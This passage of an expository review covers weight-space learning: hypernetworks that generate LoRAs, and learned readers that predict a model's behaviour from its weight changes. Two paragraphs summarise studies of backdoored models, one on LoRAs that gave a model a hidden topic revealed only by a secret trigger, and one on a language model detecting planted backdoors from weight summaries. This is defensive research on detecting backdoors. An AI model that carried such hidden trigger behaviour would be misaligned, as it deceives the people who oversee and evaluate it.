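Hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of other networks, already do something like this. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), they learn from how well the resulting network performs, not from examples of correct weights. *Parametric Skills* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that turns a written description of a skill into a LoRA in a single pass. During training, gradients pass through the generated LoRAs into the hypernetwork. The sceptics are therefore right that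 gradients have to be computed at some point, but they don't have to be computed again for each new edit.

The resulting edits also differ from those gradient descent would have produced. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRAs that hypernetworks generated from documents with LoRAs fine-tuned on documents. The fine-tuned LoRAs were nearly at right angles to one another, while the generated ones were much more alike and concentrated their effect in fewer directions.

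Producing a useful edit is different from predicting what an arbitrary edit will do. Three studies come closer to predicting effects by training or prompting models to read weight changes.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict properties of LoRAs from their weights alone. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of matrices can represent the same edit. *W2T* therefore first converts each pair to a standard form. For LoRAs of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions of scores on a science test correlated with the real scores at 0.99, with an average error of about 0.3 percentage points. The model was much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in a LoRA's training texts, scoring 0.61 where chance is 0.5. Both tests used new LoRAs from the same collection as those the model was trained on.

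Goel, Kim and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a changed model describe its own change, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). Each of the 4,660 LoRAs they prepared gave a model a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. On 100 new LoRAs, the descriptions of the hidden topic scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 questions without the code. The adapter also worked on changes hidden behind a different kind of trigger. But an adapter trained to describe hidden topics was essentially useless at summarising news that a model had learned. The method also requires running the changed model.

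Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights. The language model found hidden behaviour in 40 of 47 models that had it and raised a false alarm on 7 of 320 that didn't. It found none of 48 cases in which LoRA had planted the behaviour. A simple check that ran the models on six examples found 41 of those 48 and 46 of the 47, though the difference on the 47 was small enough to be chance.

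These results support doubts about the benefit of learned readers more than doubts about whether they are possible. Learned readers can extract information about behaviour from a weight change, but so far they work best on changes made by training methods similar to those they learned from, and running the changed model often takes little compute. All three studies used changes made by training, so they don't show whether a learned reader could predict the effect of zeroing a few chosen weights. COAR does learn to predict ablations, but it starts from scratch for each network. A predictor more like the protein models would have to apply what it learned from one network to another.
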